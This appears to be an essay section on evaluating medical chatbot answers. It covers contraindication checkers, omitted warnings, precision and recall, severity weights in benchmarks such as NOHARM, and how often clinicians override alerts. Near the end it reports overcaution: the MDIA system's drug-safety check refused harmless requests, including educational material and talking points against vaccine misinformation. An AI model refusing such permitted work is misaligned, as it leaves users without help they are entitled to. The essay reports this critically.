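To test whether a graph helps a checker catch advice that the passages support but the patient's condition rules out, the cases should come in pairs that differ in one fact about the patient, as in MedPIC-Bench. For example, both cases in a pair could have the same passages and the same answer recommending propranolol for migraine, but only one patient would have asthma.

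Clinicians would then judge each case twice. They would first decide from the passages alone whether the text supports the recommendation. They would then use the current drug label and the patient's details to decide whether the advice violates a contraindication. The most important cases are those in which the text supports advice that violates a contraindication. MedRAGChecker's human study could not identify these cases.

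Researchers should run the text-only and combined checkers on identical cases and report two rates:

$$\text{catch rate} = \frac{\text{violations flagged}}{\text{all violations}} \qquad\qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{\text{safe cases flagged}}{\text{all safe cases}}$$

An evaluation needs to report both how many violations a checker catches and how often it flags acceptable claims, because a checker that flags everything has a perfect catch rate. The number of violations tested also matters. If a checker catches 70% of 86 violations, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, which is larger than the improvement Ji and colleagues reported. With 400 violations, it would be about 4.5 points.

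The graph would need links for contraindications, and the clinicians' answer key would have to be independent of the graph. Researchers should report separately on cases where the graph has no relevant link, because the combined checker can do no better in those cases than one that uses only the text. They should also compare the combined checker with a simple program that searches the drug's label for each of the patient's conditions, because the graph adds little if that program does equally well.

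Some of the safe cases should be difficult, such as metformin for a man whose eGFR is 56 or carvedilol for stable heart failure. Easier cases would not reveal the false alarms that occur when a graph's entries leave out details like the eGFR or whether the heart failure is stable.

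## Warnings that an answer leaves out

A checker examines the claims that an answer makes, so even one that catches every false claim cannot detect a missing warning. Recommending something harmful is an *error of commission*, and leaving out something the patient needs is an *error of omission*. When a drug has a contraindication, a chatbot can make the first error by recommending the drug to a patient who must avoid it, or the second by describing the drug without saying who must avoid it.

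Suppose someone asks about sumatriptan, a drug that people take to stop a migraine attack once it has begun. The answer contains five claims:

1. Sumatriptan is a prescription drug.
2. It is for treating migraine attacks in adults.
3. It is for migraine with or without aura.
4. The tablets come in strengths of 25, 50 and 100 mg.
5. The FDA first approved it in 1992.

All five claims are true. NDCList's *FDA Label for Sumatriptan* gives the uses and strengths, and a 2025 label on file at the FDA gives the approval date, so the answer scores 100%. But according to the label that DrugCentral reproduces, sumatriptan is contraindicated in people with coronary artery disease, including anyone who has had a heart attack, and in people who have had a stroke. The answer doesn't warn readers with either history about this danger.

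Adding the warning would not improve the score, because six supported claims out of six is also 100%. If the search found no passage about sumatriptan and the heart, the warning would count as unsupported and the score would fall to five out of six, or 83%. This is a realistic risk, since Rayeed and colleagues found that Wikipedia and PubMed abstracts leave out most contraindications. On their sumatriptan question, all three of the larger models named a related heart disease instead of the correct condition when given ordinary text, but answered correctly when given the label.

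Chatbots do leave out such warnings. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) describes one that suggested the antidepressant bupropion to a first-time user without mentioning the boxed warning about suicidal thoughts, and another that recommended the antidepressant sertraline without discussing alcohol.

### Precision and recall

Two measures separate what an answer gets right from what it covers. *Precision* is the share of the answer's claims that the evidence supports. *Recall* is the share of the facts the answer should contain that it does contain. For an answer with claims *C* and a list *F* of required facts,

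$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{claims in } C \text{ that the evidence supports}}{|C|} \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{facts in } F \text{ that the answer covers}}{|F|}$$

Suppose the four required facts about sumatriptan are that it treats migraine attacks in adults and that people with coronary artery disease, a past stroke or uncontrolled high blood pressure must not take it. An answer that states only the first fact has a precision of 100% but a recall of 25%, because it leaves out all three warnings.

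Recall is only as reliable as the list used to measure it, and some methods don't use a list. *VERISCORE* (2024) sets a target number of claims, *K*, equal to the median number in all the models' answers, and gives full recall to any answer with at least *K* supported claims, regardless of what it leaves out. If *K* were five, the sumatriptan answer would score 100% for recall as well.

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, do build a list. Their software retrieves documents about the question, extracts the facts in them and asks a language model to rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for how central it is to the topic. The ratings become an importance score, and recall is then

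$$\text{weighted recall} = \frac{\text{total importance of the facts covered}}{\text{total importance of all the facts on the list}}$$

All six models tested had lower recall than precision on biographies and on a set of varied writing tasks. On a third set, covering 38 topics, three of the six had higher recall than precision.

The method has two weaknesses for drug warnings. Neither rating measures harm, so a rare but fatal reaction could count for less than the drug's mechanism. The list also contains only what the retrieved documents mention. Rayeed and colleagues report that articles and abstracts about the antifungal drug ketoconazole did not mention torsades de pointes, a dangerous heart rhythm, although the drug's label does. An answer that omitted it could still have perfect recall against a list drawn from those articles.

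### Which warnings were required?

No answer can include everything, so someone has to choose which warnings to give. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) cites earlier work that found it impossible, in most cases, to list every claim an ideal long answer should contain. Reciting a whole drug label would also make the one warning that matters to the reader hard to find.

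In *K-QA* (Manes, Ronn and colleagues, 2024), doctors decided what an answer must include. They wrote answers to 201 questions from real patients, split them into 1,589 statements and marked 892 as "Must Have." The best language model covered 67.7% of these. The paper's example of a Must Have is "providing all contraindications for a drug," a demanding standard for a drug like sumatriptan. The work took about 450 hours and cost roughly $29,500, or nearly $150 per question. *K-QA* uses questions that doctors could answer without knowing the patient's history, so the Must Have lists could not be tailored to a particular patient.

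Other schemes rank contraindications differently. *GAPS* (2025) reserves its top tier for the core recommendation and puts "key qualifiers" in the second, which would presumably include many contraindications. *HealMed* (2026) lowers an answer's completeness score for omitting a contraindication only if the expert's reference answer includes it, so a model is not penalized for omitting a warning that the expert also left out.

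A patient's details can shorten the list of warnings an answer needs. *MDIA* (2026), a system for medical questions, checks a small table that pairs drugs with patient conditions before it writes. For example, the table pairs loperamide, which treats diarrhea, with fever, because the drug is contraindicated when certain infections cause the diarrhea. If a pair matches, the system refuses or inserts a warning. A warning is therefore compulsory only when it applies to the patient, but the table must list the right condition. Its entry for beta-blockers is "decompensated asthma," meaning asthma that is out of control, so it might not match a patient with stable asthma who asks about propranolol.

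A definition of an incomplete answer based on harm seems the most useful. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls an answer incomplete if a patient who relied on it could choose something unsafe, or put off care they need, because of what it left out. When the patient's conditions are known, the answer mainly needs the warnings that apply to them. When they are unknown, it should at least mention the serious contraindications that a reader could plausibly have, which for sumatriptan include heart disease and stroke.

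### Why models miss what is missing

Language models are poor at applying even a clear definition. DeLucia and colleagues asked three models to separate complete from incomplete answers and compared the results with clinicians' judgments. They used AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen incomplete answer as less complete than a randomly chosen complete one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the models scored between 0.49 and 0.66. Clinicians using the models' rankings to find 90% of the incomplete answers would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers.

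When a model and a clinician both rated an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only 24.6% of the time. In one case, the clinician cited missing advice to avoid weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the model listed missing contraindications such as preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found a similar weakness in models that check doctors' notes against transcripts of consultations. They made pairs of notes that differed by one error and tested whether a model scored the flawed note lower. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, eight judge setups scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. They attribute the gap to omissions leaving no text for the model to examine.

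Rewording the instructions did not solve the problem, but having the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped. One version of this method detected 36.9% of the notes with omissions and falsely flagged 6.2% of complete notes. Another detected 24.6% and falsely flagged 2.7%. Both versions missed most of the notes with omissions, but the approach should suit drug warnings because a drug's label already lists the contraindications. A checker could test whether the answer mentions each relevant one.

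### NOHARM: scoring both kinds of error

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025; substantially revised in 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on the balance between the two kinds of error. This benchmark has 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford, ten from each of ten specialties. Each case also has ten variants with added or changed details that should not affect the advice.

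For each case, the team compiled a list of actions that a doctor might take, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. There were 4,249 actions in all. Three physicians rated each one, which produced 12,747 ratings on the following scale:

| Rating | Should the answer recommend the action? | Error, and the harm it could do |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Yes | Omission, severe |
| 8 | Yes | Omission, moderate |
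| 7 | Yes | Omission, mild |
| 4–6 | Uncertain | None assigned |
| 3 | No | Commission, mild |
| 2 | No | Commission, moderate |
| 1 | No | Commission, severe |

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. Software based on language models checks each answer against the list, and it agreed with physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with one another.

Mild, moderate and severe items have weights of 1, 8 and 24. Weighted precision is the share of the answer's matched recommendations that are appropriate, and weighted recall is the share of the appropriate actions that the answer includes. Their harmonic mean is the main score:

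$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Take an invented case with four appropriate actions, whose weights are 24, 8, 8 and 1, for a total of 41.

| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes all four actions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Omits the action with a weight of 24 | 100% | 41% | 59% |
| Includes all four, plus a drug that could do severe harm | 63% | 100% | 77% |

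With equal weights, the second answer would have scored 86%. The third answer's fairly good score shows that correct advice can offset a dangerous recommendation in the scoring. This does not happen with the share of cases with a severe error, which Wu and colleagues report separately.

The team chose the weights to keep the leaderboard stable, not to estimate how much worse a severe error is than a mild one. They ranked the models under many combinations of weights and looked for combinations whose rankings barely changed when the weights moved slightly. They then chose the lowest weights for which the correlation between neighboring rankings reached 0.95. These weights could still overstate or understate how much worse some harms are than others.

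### Most severe errors were omissions

Wu and colleagues focused on 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that answer from retrieved literature. Potentially severe errors occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. All its errors are omissions, because doing nothing never violates a contraindication.

A cautious chatbot can fail in the same way. *IatroBench* (2026) scores harm from omission separately, on a scale from 0 to 4. On one question about harm reduction (making a risky behavior less dangerous), GPT-5.2 scored 4, the worst possible, while four of the other five models scored 1.

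Across all the systems in NOHARM, omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Recommending a contraindicated drug is an error of commission, so a perfect check for contraindication violations would have addressed fewer than one in five severe errors. Failing to warn a patient is an omission, which a measure such as SafetyErr misses because it counts only claims that an answer makes. Omissions accounted for a larger share of the severe errors in weaker models than in stronger ones, so that share may fall as systems improve.

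NOHARM's omissions also include tests, treatments and referrals, and many concerned counseling and follow-up, so it is unclear how many were missing warnings. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their grading was strict and often counted an action as omitted when the answer only implied it. The rates are also based on the assumption that a doctor would follow the answer as if it were complete, so they are not estimates of how often patients would be harmed.

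Doctors who use AI can introduce further omissions. In a randomized study, 101 US physicians each wrote plans for six cases, and their plans scored higher when they had access to AI. The AI-assisted plans still scored below those of many AI systems working alone, partly because the physicians often left out good recommendations the AI had given them.

### Does retrieving literature make answers safer?

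In NOHARM, answering from medical literature was associated with safer advice. The four clinical tools had the lowest rates of severe error, with no statistically significant differences among them, and as a group they outscored four leading general models. They also lost less accuracy when irrelevant details of a case changed. The company AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) identifies its own tool as the one that made a potentially severe error in 2.9% of cases, or about one in 35, and gives its F1 score as 86.15%.

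The comparison does not show that retrieval caused the difference, because these commercial products also have their own instructions and design. Wu and colleagues did not test whether the products' citations supported the advice. In a smaller test, scores were lower through the products' ordinary interfaces than through the connections used for automated testing in every case where both were available.

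Another comparison had the opposite result. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, reported that general models beat two specialized tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate's AI product. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, describes the dispute that followed publication in *Nature Medicine*. The makers of both tools criticized the methods, and OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. Critics noted that general models may have seen the answers to the public test questions during training. However, the general models did better on 100 new questions from physicians, where doctors judged the answers without knowing which system had written them. A later study favored OpenEvidence, but the company helped develop the study and collect its data.

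*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) tested the same two models with and without retrieval. Medical experts judged only 21.8% of the top 16 retrieved passages relevant. Retrieval lowered the share of GPT-4o's answers that were factually correct from 68.0% to 62.0%, and made both models' answers slightly less complete. In a later test on exam questions, better searching and filtering raised average accuracy for all nine models compared with ordinary retrieval, but the two strongest did no better than without retrieval.

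The effect of retrieval on omissions depended on what the search found. When it found a passage containing an essential fact and Llama-3.1-8B cited it, the model included the fact 57.1% of the time, up from 51.9% without retrieval. When the search found no such passage, the rate fell from 46.7% to 39.4%. The model left out facts that it had given from memory without retrieval, so a search that misses a contraindication can remove a warning that the patient would otherwise have received.

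## How heavily a contraindication error should count

Suppose a checker does notice that an answer calls propranolol safe for a patient with asthma. Under FActScore's formula, this mistake lowers the score by exactly as much as a wrong publication date. A *severity weight* is a number that makes an error count for more or less according to the harm it could do. If claim *i* has weight *w*ᵢ, and *c*ᵢ is 1 when the claim is correct and 0 when it is not, the weighted score is

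$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary share of correct claims. The case for giving contraindication errors a larger weight has four premises:

1. Errors in medical advice differ greatly in the harm they can do.
2. A plain average counts them all equally, so it can rank a dangerous answer above a safer one.
3. The type of relation in a claim, such as drug–disease, helps to predict how much harm an error would do.
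4. Developers can choose the weights on a basis that they can defend.

Each of these is open to a reasonable objection.

### Errors differ in harm

A wrong publication date is clearly harmless and a contraindicated drug can clearly kill, but clinicians often disagree about the severity of errors in between. Severity ratings could therefore be little more than opinion. In *ReEvalMed*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) analyzed an older dataset in which six radiologists had counted the errors in the same chest X-ray reports. For clinically significant errors, the average correlation between two radiologists' counts ranged from 0.12 to 0.55, depending on the kind of error and the set of reports.

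Physicians seem to agree better when they rate a specific action for a specific patient. In NOHARM, the benchmark built from questions to specialists, Wu and colleagues found that three physicians' ratings fell within a three-point range for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions. This slightly overstates their agreement, because ratings of 7, 8 and 9 count as agreement but represent mild, moderate and severe harm. Still, 84% of the ratings were identical or nearly so. This much disagreement is acceptable if the weights have a few broad levels and are not used to separate errors of similar severity.

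### A plain average can favor the dangerous answer

Two answers to the patient with asthma who wants to prevent migraines might each make nine minor claims and one about whether propranolol is safe for people with asthma.

- Answer A gets the nine minor claims right but says that propranolol is safe.
- Answer B correctly warns against propranolol but gives the wrong year for the guideline, the wrong journal and the wrong number of recommended drugs.

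Give each minor claim a weight of 1 and the severe claim a weight of *w*. The scores are then

$$A = \frac{9}{9+w} \qquad\qquad B = \frac{6+w}{9+w}$$

| Weight of the severe claim | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% |
| 3 | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 64% | 79% |
| 24 | 27% | 91% |

B ranks higher at any weight above 3, because 6 + *w* is then greater than 9. NOHARM weights severe errors at 24, but a much smaller weight would also have put these two answers in the right order.

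No weight can help if, as in the original migraine answer, the danger never appears as a claim.

The evidence is mixed on whether accurate systems also tend to be safe. If they do, a plain average will usually rank them correctly. Ren's two models for nurses in Zanzibar ranked in the same order on faithfulness and on safety. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) reports a different result for six small models that answered patients' questions from K-QA. On 50 questions with physicians' lists of required claims, the rank correlation between an answer's factual score and its risk to the patient was −0.065 (95% confidence interval −0.18 to 0.05), so the factual score barely predicted the risk. However, language models judged the risk, and clinicians might have judged it differently.

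Li and colleagues tested more directly whether common metrics respond to the seriousness of an error. They had a language model rewrite radiology reports, changing one thing at a time, and clinicians checked the results. Of the 400 pairs of original and rewritten reports, half contained a clinically significant error, such as an 8 cm mass in place of a 3 cm one, and the rest contained a harmless difference, such as "lesion" for "mass." A good metric would give low scores to the serious errors and high scores to the harmless differences.

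| Metric | What it measures | Average score, serious errors | Average score, harmless differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Shared words | 78.5 | 41.9 |
| BERTScore | Similarity in meaning | 97.3 | 93.0 |
| AlignScore | Whether one text supports the other | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| GREEN | Significant errors found by a language model | 74.3 | 74.8 |

Seven of the nine metrics tested gave higher scores to the reports with serious errors. The result for AlignScore is the most relevant here because AlignScore works much like a check for textual support. In a smaller test with five levels of severity, every metric's score was higher for reports with a single significant factual error than for reports with minor ones.

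The design exaggerates the problem because the researchers often kept only the altered passage for the harmless pairs, while the serious errors sat inside long stretches of unchanged text. The scores therefore depended largely on how much of the text had changed. That is a flaw in the metrics, since a single word can separate a safe report from a dangerous one, but the gap would probably be smaller with passages of equal length. None of the pairs concerned contraindications.

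### What the type of relation can predict

A mistake about a drug and a disease is more serious than one about who makes the drug because it is more likely to lead someone to take the drug or stop taking it. The study of risk in K-QA answers cites research on direct oral anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots. In that research, patients had 1.0 clotting events per 100 patient-years while taking the drug and 21.6 after interrupting it. A false claim that leads a patient to stop such a drug could do serious harm. This is a reason to treat whole categories of advice as risky before anyone examines the individual claims.

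But the categories are coarse. MedRAGChecker's safety-critical group, for example, includes both "Propranolol can cause tiredness" and "Propranolol is safe for people with asthma." PrimeKG has the same problem because it mixes prohibitions with warnings. Categories can also miss a dangerous claim altogether, such as the claim that bromide can replace chloride, which mentions no drug or disease.

Relation types are more useful for sorting claims than for scoring them. Software can identify these types in thousands of answers at almost no cost, so clinicians can spend their time on the claims most likely to matter.

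### Where a weight could come from

Hospitals already grade harm. The World Health Organization's scale, which *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) applies to bad medical advice, has five levels: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. Harm is severe if, for example, the patient needs life-saving treatment and suffers major, lasting damage. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) cites the Dean and Barber scale for medication errors, which grades potential harm when the patient's outcome is unknown, as it nearly always is when researchers test chatbots.

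These scales put harms in order, but they do not establish how many times worse one level is than another. A weight needs that ratio. One way to estimate it is to work out the harm that an error would be expected to cause:

$$w \propto P(\text{advice followed}) \times P(\text{injury if followed}) \times \text{severity of the injury}$$

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to." Here is the calculation for two errors, with a severity of 1 for a brief nuisance:

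| Error | Chance followed | Chance of injury | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling a patient with asthma that propranolol is safe | 50% | 1 in 13 | 30 | 1.15 |
| Telling a patient that metformin never causes diarrhea | 50% | 10% | 1 | 0.05 |

The propranolol error does about 23 times as much expected harm as the metformin error, so their weights would be 23 and 1. Only the figure of 1 in 13 comes from research, from pooled trials in which non-selective beta-blockers worsened asthma symptoms, and the other figures are guesses. The propranolol error's weight would be about 8 if the asthma attack had a severity of 10, and about 77 if the severity were 100.

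The weight also depends on who reads the answer. If the reader is a doctor who would act on the propranolol advice only 10% of the time, the weight falls from 23 to about 5. All these values are above 3, so answer B would still beat answer A. The calculation is much more reliable for showing that a contraindication error should count several times as much as a minor one than for setting an exact weight.

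Used alone, it would also give a wrong publication date a weight of almost zero. Developers who want the score to reflect accuracy as well as safety need to set a minimum weight for every claim.

Weighting all errors equally is itself a choice, and one that is hard to defend in medicine. Unequal weights are open to the objection that they are arbitrary, and a company could choose the ones that make its own product look best. A reasonable safeguard is to publish the weights before testing and report the results under several alternatives.

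Sakib, Chisty and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, took the second of these precautions. Their VB-Score, published in April 2026, combines four measures of an answer:

$$0.30 \times \text{medical terms} + 0.30 \times \text{similarity} + 0.25 \times \text{consistency} + 0.15 \times \text{lists}$$

The measures compare the answer with a trusted reference text, checking whether it names the same drugs, diseases and doses, has a similar meaning, avoids contradictions, and has the same items in its lists. Three models ranked in the same order under all five sets of weights the team tried, including one that raised the weight on consistency to 45%.

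This stability supports the ranking but does not show that the weights are right, because a model that leads on most of the measures will come first under almost any weights. NOHARM's weights, also chosen for stable rankings, have the same limitation.

VB-Score also assigns weights by type of measurement, not by harm. Sakib and colleagues justify the 30% weight on medical terms by pointing out that wrong drug names, wrong doses and omitted contraindications are a leading cause of preventable injury. Yet within that 30%, leaving out "asthma" lowers the score no more than leaving out "cough." An answer that contradicts the reference can lose at most 25 points for the contradiction.

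### Four ways to count a dangerous error

Developers can build severity into a score in at least four ways. The table applies each to answers A and B.

| Design | Answer A (one dangerous error) | Answer B (three minor errors) | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights by relation type | 27%, or 76% in the case described below | 91%, or 29% in the same case | Mild and severe errors of one type count equally |
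| Weights by judged severity | 27% | 91% | Clinicians have to rate the claims |
| A separate safety rate | 90%, with one dangerous error | 70%, with none | There may be no single winner |
| One dangerous error fails the answer | Fail | Pass, with 70% | A false alarm can fail a good answer |

**Weights by relation type.** Software can apply these weights without a clinician's help, but they can rank a dangerous answer above a safer one. Suppose B's three errors concern minor side effects, such as whether propranolol causes tiredness, and that every safety-critical claim, including those about side effects, has a weight of 24. Each answer now has four such claims and six others with a weight of 1, for a total weight of 102. A, the dangerous answer, loses 24 points and scores 76%, while B loses 72 and scores 29%.

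*OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), a test of how well language models review proposed cancer treatments, weights types of mistake instead. Approving an unsupported therapy has the largest weight, 0.30, and failing to catch unsafe overconfidence the smallest, 0.05. This is sensible, because endorsing the wrong therapy can injure a patient directly. But since the score is a sum, a model that approved every unsupported therapy could in principle still get 70 out of 100 by doing everything else perfectly.

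**Weights by judged severity.** The most developed example is CSEDB, a benchmark that Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) present in *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*. It has 2,069 open-ended questions under 30 criteria, 17 for safety and 13 for effectiveness. Seven senior clinicians, three specialists in medical data and two in language models gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 5 over three rounds of consultation, so a question about a heart attack can count up to five times as much as a routine one.

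Eight of the safety criteria concern absolute contraindications, such as codeine for children. On these, an answer scores 1 if it respects the contraindication and 0 if it does not, however good the rest of it is. For situations that need more judgment, an answer earns points under several rules. Wang and colleagues give the example of a patient with kidney disease and three rules worth 5, 4 and 3 points. A model that identifies only the main contraindication gets 5 of the 12 points, or 42%. By the same arithmetic, a model that misses the contraindication but satisfies the other two rules gets 58%, so even a weight of 5 is too small to keep it from scoring higher than the first model.

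The six models tested averaged 54.7% for safety and 62.3% for effectiveness, and their scores were 13.3% lower in high-risk situations than in ordinary ones. On absolutely contraindicated drugs, their scores ranged from 0.09 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.92 for MedGPT. These comparisons need caution because Medlinker, which makes MedGPT, employs several of the researchers, and DeepSeek-R1, another tested model, also graded the answers. Claude's score of 0.10 for diagnosing common conditions is so low that something may have gone wrong with its test. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

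The benchmark's results also support looking beyond average scores, since good answers on other attempts don't help a patient who receives a bad one. Each model answered 60 of the questions ten times. DeepSeek-R1's expected worst score was roughly 0.6 to 0.8 with one to three attempts, but about 0.4 with ten.

NOHARM has a separate safety rate alongside its weighted score. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) applies the same idea to single answers. The rubric grades seven aspects of an answer from 1 to 5. On harm avoidance, an answer that recommends a contraindicated treatment gets a 1, and one that omits an essential warning gets a 2.

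The rubric also has a separate flag for safety-critical errors, which a high average score cannot remove. Before seeing any answers, case writers must list the actions and omissions that would trigger the flag, so that they cannot adjust the standard to suit a favorite model.

The rubric's optional weights show why the flag is necessary. Safety makes up 25% of the total for communication with patients, 10% for diagnosis and only 5% for summarizing long medical records. With the 5% weighting, an answer that scored 1 for safety and 5 for everything else would average 4.8 out of 5, though a contraindicated recommendation would probably lower the score for factual accuracy too. Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested whether clinicians apply the rubric consistently, and they stress that an answer without a flag is not necessarily safe.

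Measuring rare errors requires large samples. If a system makes no contraindication errors in 100 answers, its true error rate could still be as high as 3%. Reporting informativeness and safety separately may also leave two systems without a clear ranking, if one is more informative and the other is safer. I think this is an advantage, because a hospital can then decide how much risk to accept.

**One dangerous error fails the answer.** This rule matches how most people would judge a doctor who prescribed propranolol to a patient with asthma. It depends heavily on the checker, though. If a checker wrongly flags 10% of safe claims, and its mistakes are independent, a perfectly safe answer with ten claims fails 65% of the time:

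$$1 - 0.9^{10} = 0.65$$

Reducing the false-alarm rate to 1% lowers this to just under 10%. The rule also encourages systems to say as little as possible, unless it covers dangerous omissions too.

The separate rate seems the best basis for comparing systems because other parts of the score cannot hide it. Severity weights are useful for the many errors that are neither trivial nor dangerous. Automatic failure makes sense when the contraindication is absolute, the patient clearly has the condition, and a person has confirmed the error.

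### When a warning is worth its cost

Weighting contraindication errors heavily encourages developers to build checkers that warn often, and needless warnings also do harm. A patient with stable heart failure who is frightened out of taking carvedilol loses a drug that could prolong their life. Language models already tend to keep applying a warning after the reason for it has gone.

Let *p* be the probability that a piece of advice violates a contraindication, and suppose that missing a violation costs *R* times as much as a false alarm. A warning is worth giving when the expected cost of staying silent is greater:

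$$p \times R > (1-p) \times 1 \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad p > \frac{1}{1+R}$$

If *R* is 24, a warning is due at any probability above 1 in 25, or 4%. For a relative contraindication, whose risk a doctor can often manage, *R* might be 5, and the threshold would rise to 17%. (NOHARM's 24 compares a severe error with a mild one, so it is borrowed here only as an illustration. A missed violation and a false alarm need their own comparison.)

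A low threshold produces many false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 claims violate a contraindication, and the checker flags 90% of the violations and clears 90% of the safe claims. It would then flag 18 violations and 98 safe claims.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Safe claim | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 alarms (about 16%) are real, but that is well above the 4% threshold, so each alarm is worth reading. If a false alarm counts as one unit, the 20 violations missed without a checker total 480 units. With the checker, two missed violations and 98 false alarms total 146.

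This calculation assumes that people act on the alarms. Suppose instead that they act on only a fraction *a* of them, chosen without regard to which are real, and that every false alarm still costs one unit of time and attention. The checker then does more good than harm only if

$$24 \times 18 \times a > 98 \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad a > 0.23$$

If readers ignore more than about 77% of its alarms, the checker is worse than having no checker, even though it catches 90% of the violations. Clearing 98% of safe claims instead of 90% would help a great deal, because there would be only about 20 false alarms and nearly half of all alarms would be real.

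### How often doctors override alerts

Prescribing software has warned doctors about contraindications for years, so we have some idea of how people respond to these warnings. *Safer prescription of drugs* (Pons-Mesquida, Oms-Arias et al., 2021) is a study of a system that 6,411 primary care physicians in Catalonia used from 2016 to 2018. The system checks each new prescription against the patient's age, diagnoses, test results and other drugs.

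| Type of alert | Alerts | Drug not prescribed |
|---|---|---|
| Contraindication because of a health problem or test result | 208,365 | 30% |
| Drug that can harm a fetus, during pregnancy | 34,063 | 34% |
| Absolute contraindication with a notice from Spain's medicines agency | 229,612 | 26% |
| All alerts | 4,379,866 | 28% |

The doctors prescribed the drug anyway after about 70% of the alerts about health problems. They were no more likely to heed the agency's absolute contraindications, even though the software marked these in red. The figures somewhat overstate how often doctors disregarded the advice, because Pons-Mesquida and colleagues counted an alert as accepted only if the doctor did not prescribe the drug. A doctor who prescribed it but followed a recommendation to lower the dose or monitor the patient was not counted as accepting the alert.

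Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Only one study separated out drug–disease alerts, and doctors in it overrode 47% of those, compared with 90% of alerts about drugs in pregnancy. Its data are from 2004 and 2005, and the review does not report how many of these overrides were justified.

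Doctors are sometimes right to override an alert. At one large teaching hospital, they overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about "very severe" interactions between drugs, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended something different in only 3.2% of cases. Many of the alerts were false alarms, partly because the software did not account for details such as the patient's ECG.

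Overrides of kidney alerts are more worrying. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that doctors overrode 78.2% of these alerts. Poly and colleagues, who include this study among their 23, report that reviewers considered only 29.4% of the overrides appropriate, so doctors were usually wrong to dismiss the alerts. The alerts concern the same kind of risk as metformin's kidney limit.

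The number of alerts may be part of the reason. In two Saudi hospitals, software generated 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients, and doctors overrode 95% of all alerts (*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*). But when reviewers examined 16 alerts for patients with G6PD deficiency, an inherited condition in which certain drugs destroy red blood cells, they judged all 16 appropriate. A doctor who has dismissed hundreds of pointless alerts may not notice a valid one.

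Doctors in these studies could see the patient and the record. A patient warned by a chatbot may be more likely than a doctor to follow the warning, which would make both correct and false warnings matter more. None of these studies measured this.

### A safety check applied too widely

A contraindication check that is applied too broadly can lower a system's score, as happened with the medical question-answering system *MDIA*. Its developers tested it on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks from clinicians' conversations that software grades against weighted criteria. At first, the drug-safety check ran only on writing tasks. When the developers extended it to every type of task, the score on a 50-task sample fell by 13.8 percentage points.

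The system had begun to refuse harmless requests that named a drug, including requests for educational material and for help answering misinformation. The developers give the example of a request for talking points for a discussion with a colleague who believes that vaccines cause autism. They then limited the check to documents that direct a patient's treatment, such as translated prescriptions and discharge instructions. They credit this narrower check with raising the score by 2.2 points on all 525 tasks and by 5.0 points on tasks designed to provoke unsafe answers.

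Neither figure is precise. The standard error was about 7 points with 50 tasks and about 2 points with 525, so the loss was roughly twice its standard error and the gain about equal to its own. The developers also learned not to trust small samples when another change seemed to add 3.4 points on 50 tasks but lost 2.5 points on the full set. The refusals are better evidence than the exact score because they have an obvious cause. Talking points about vaccines and autism do not advise anyone to take a drug, so there was no contraindication to violate.
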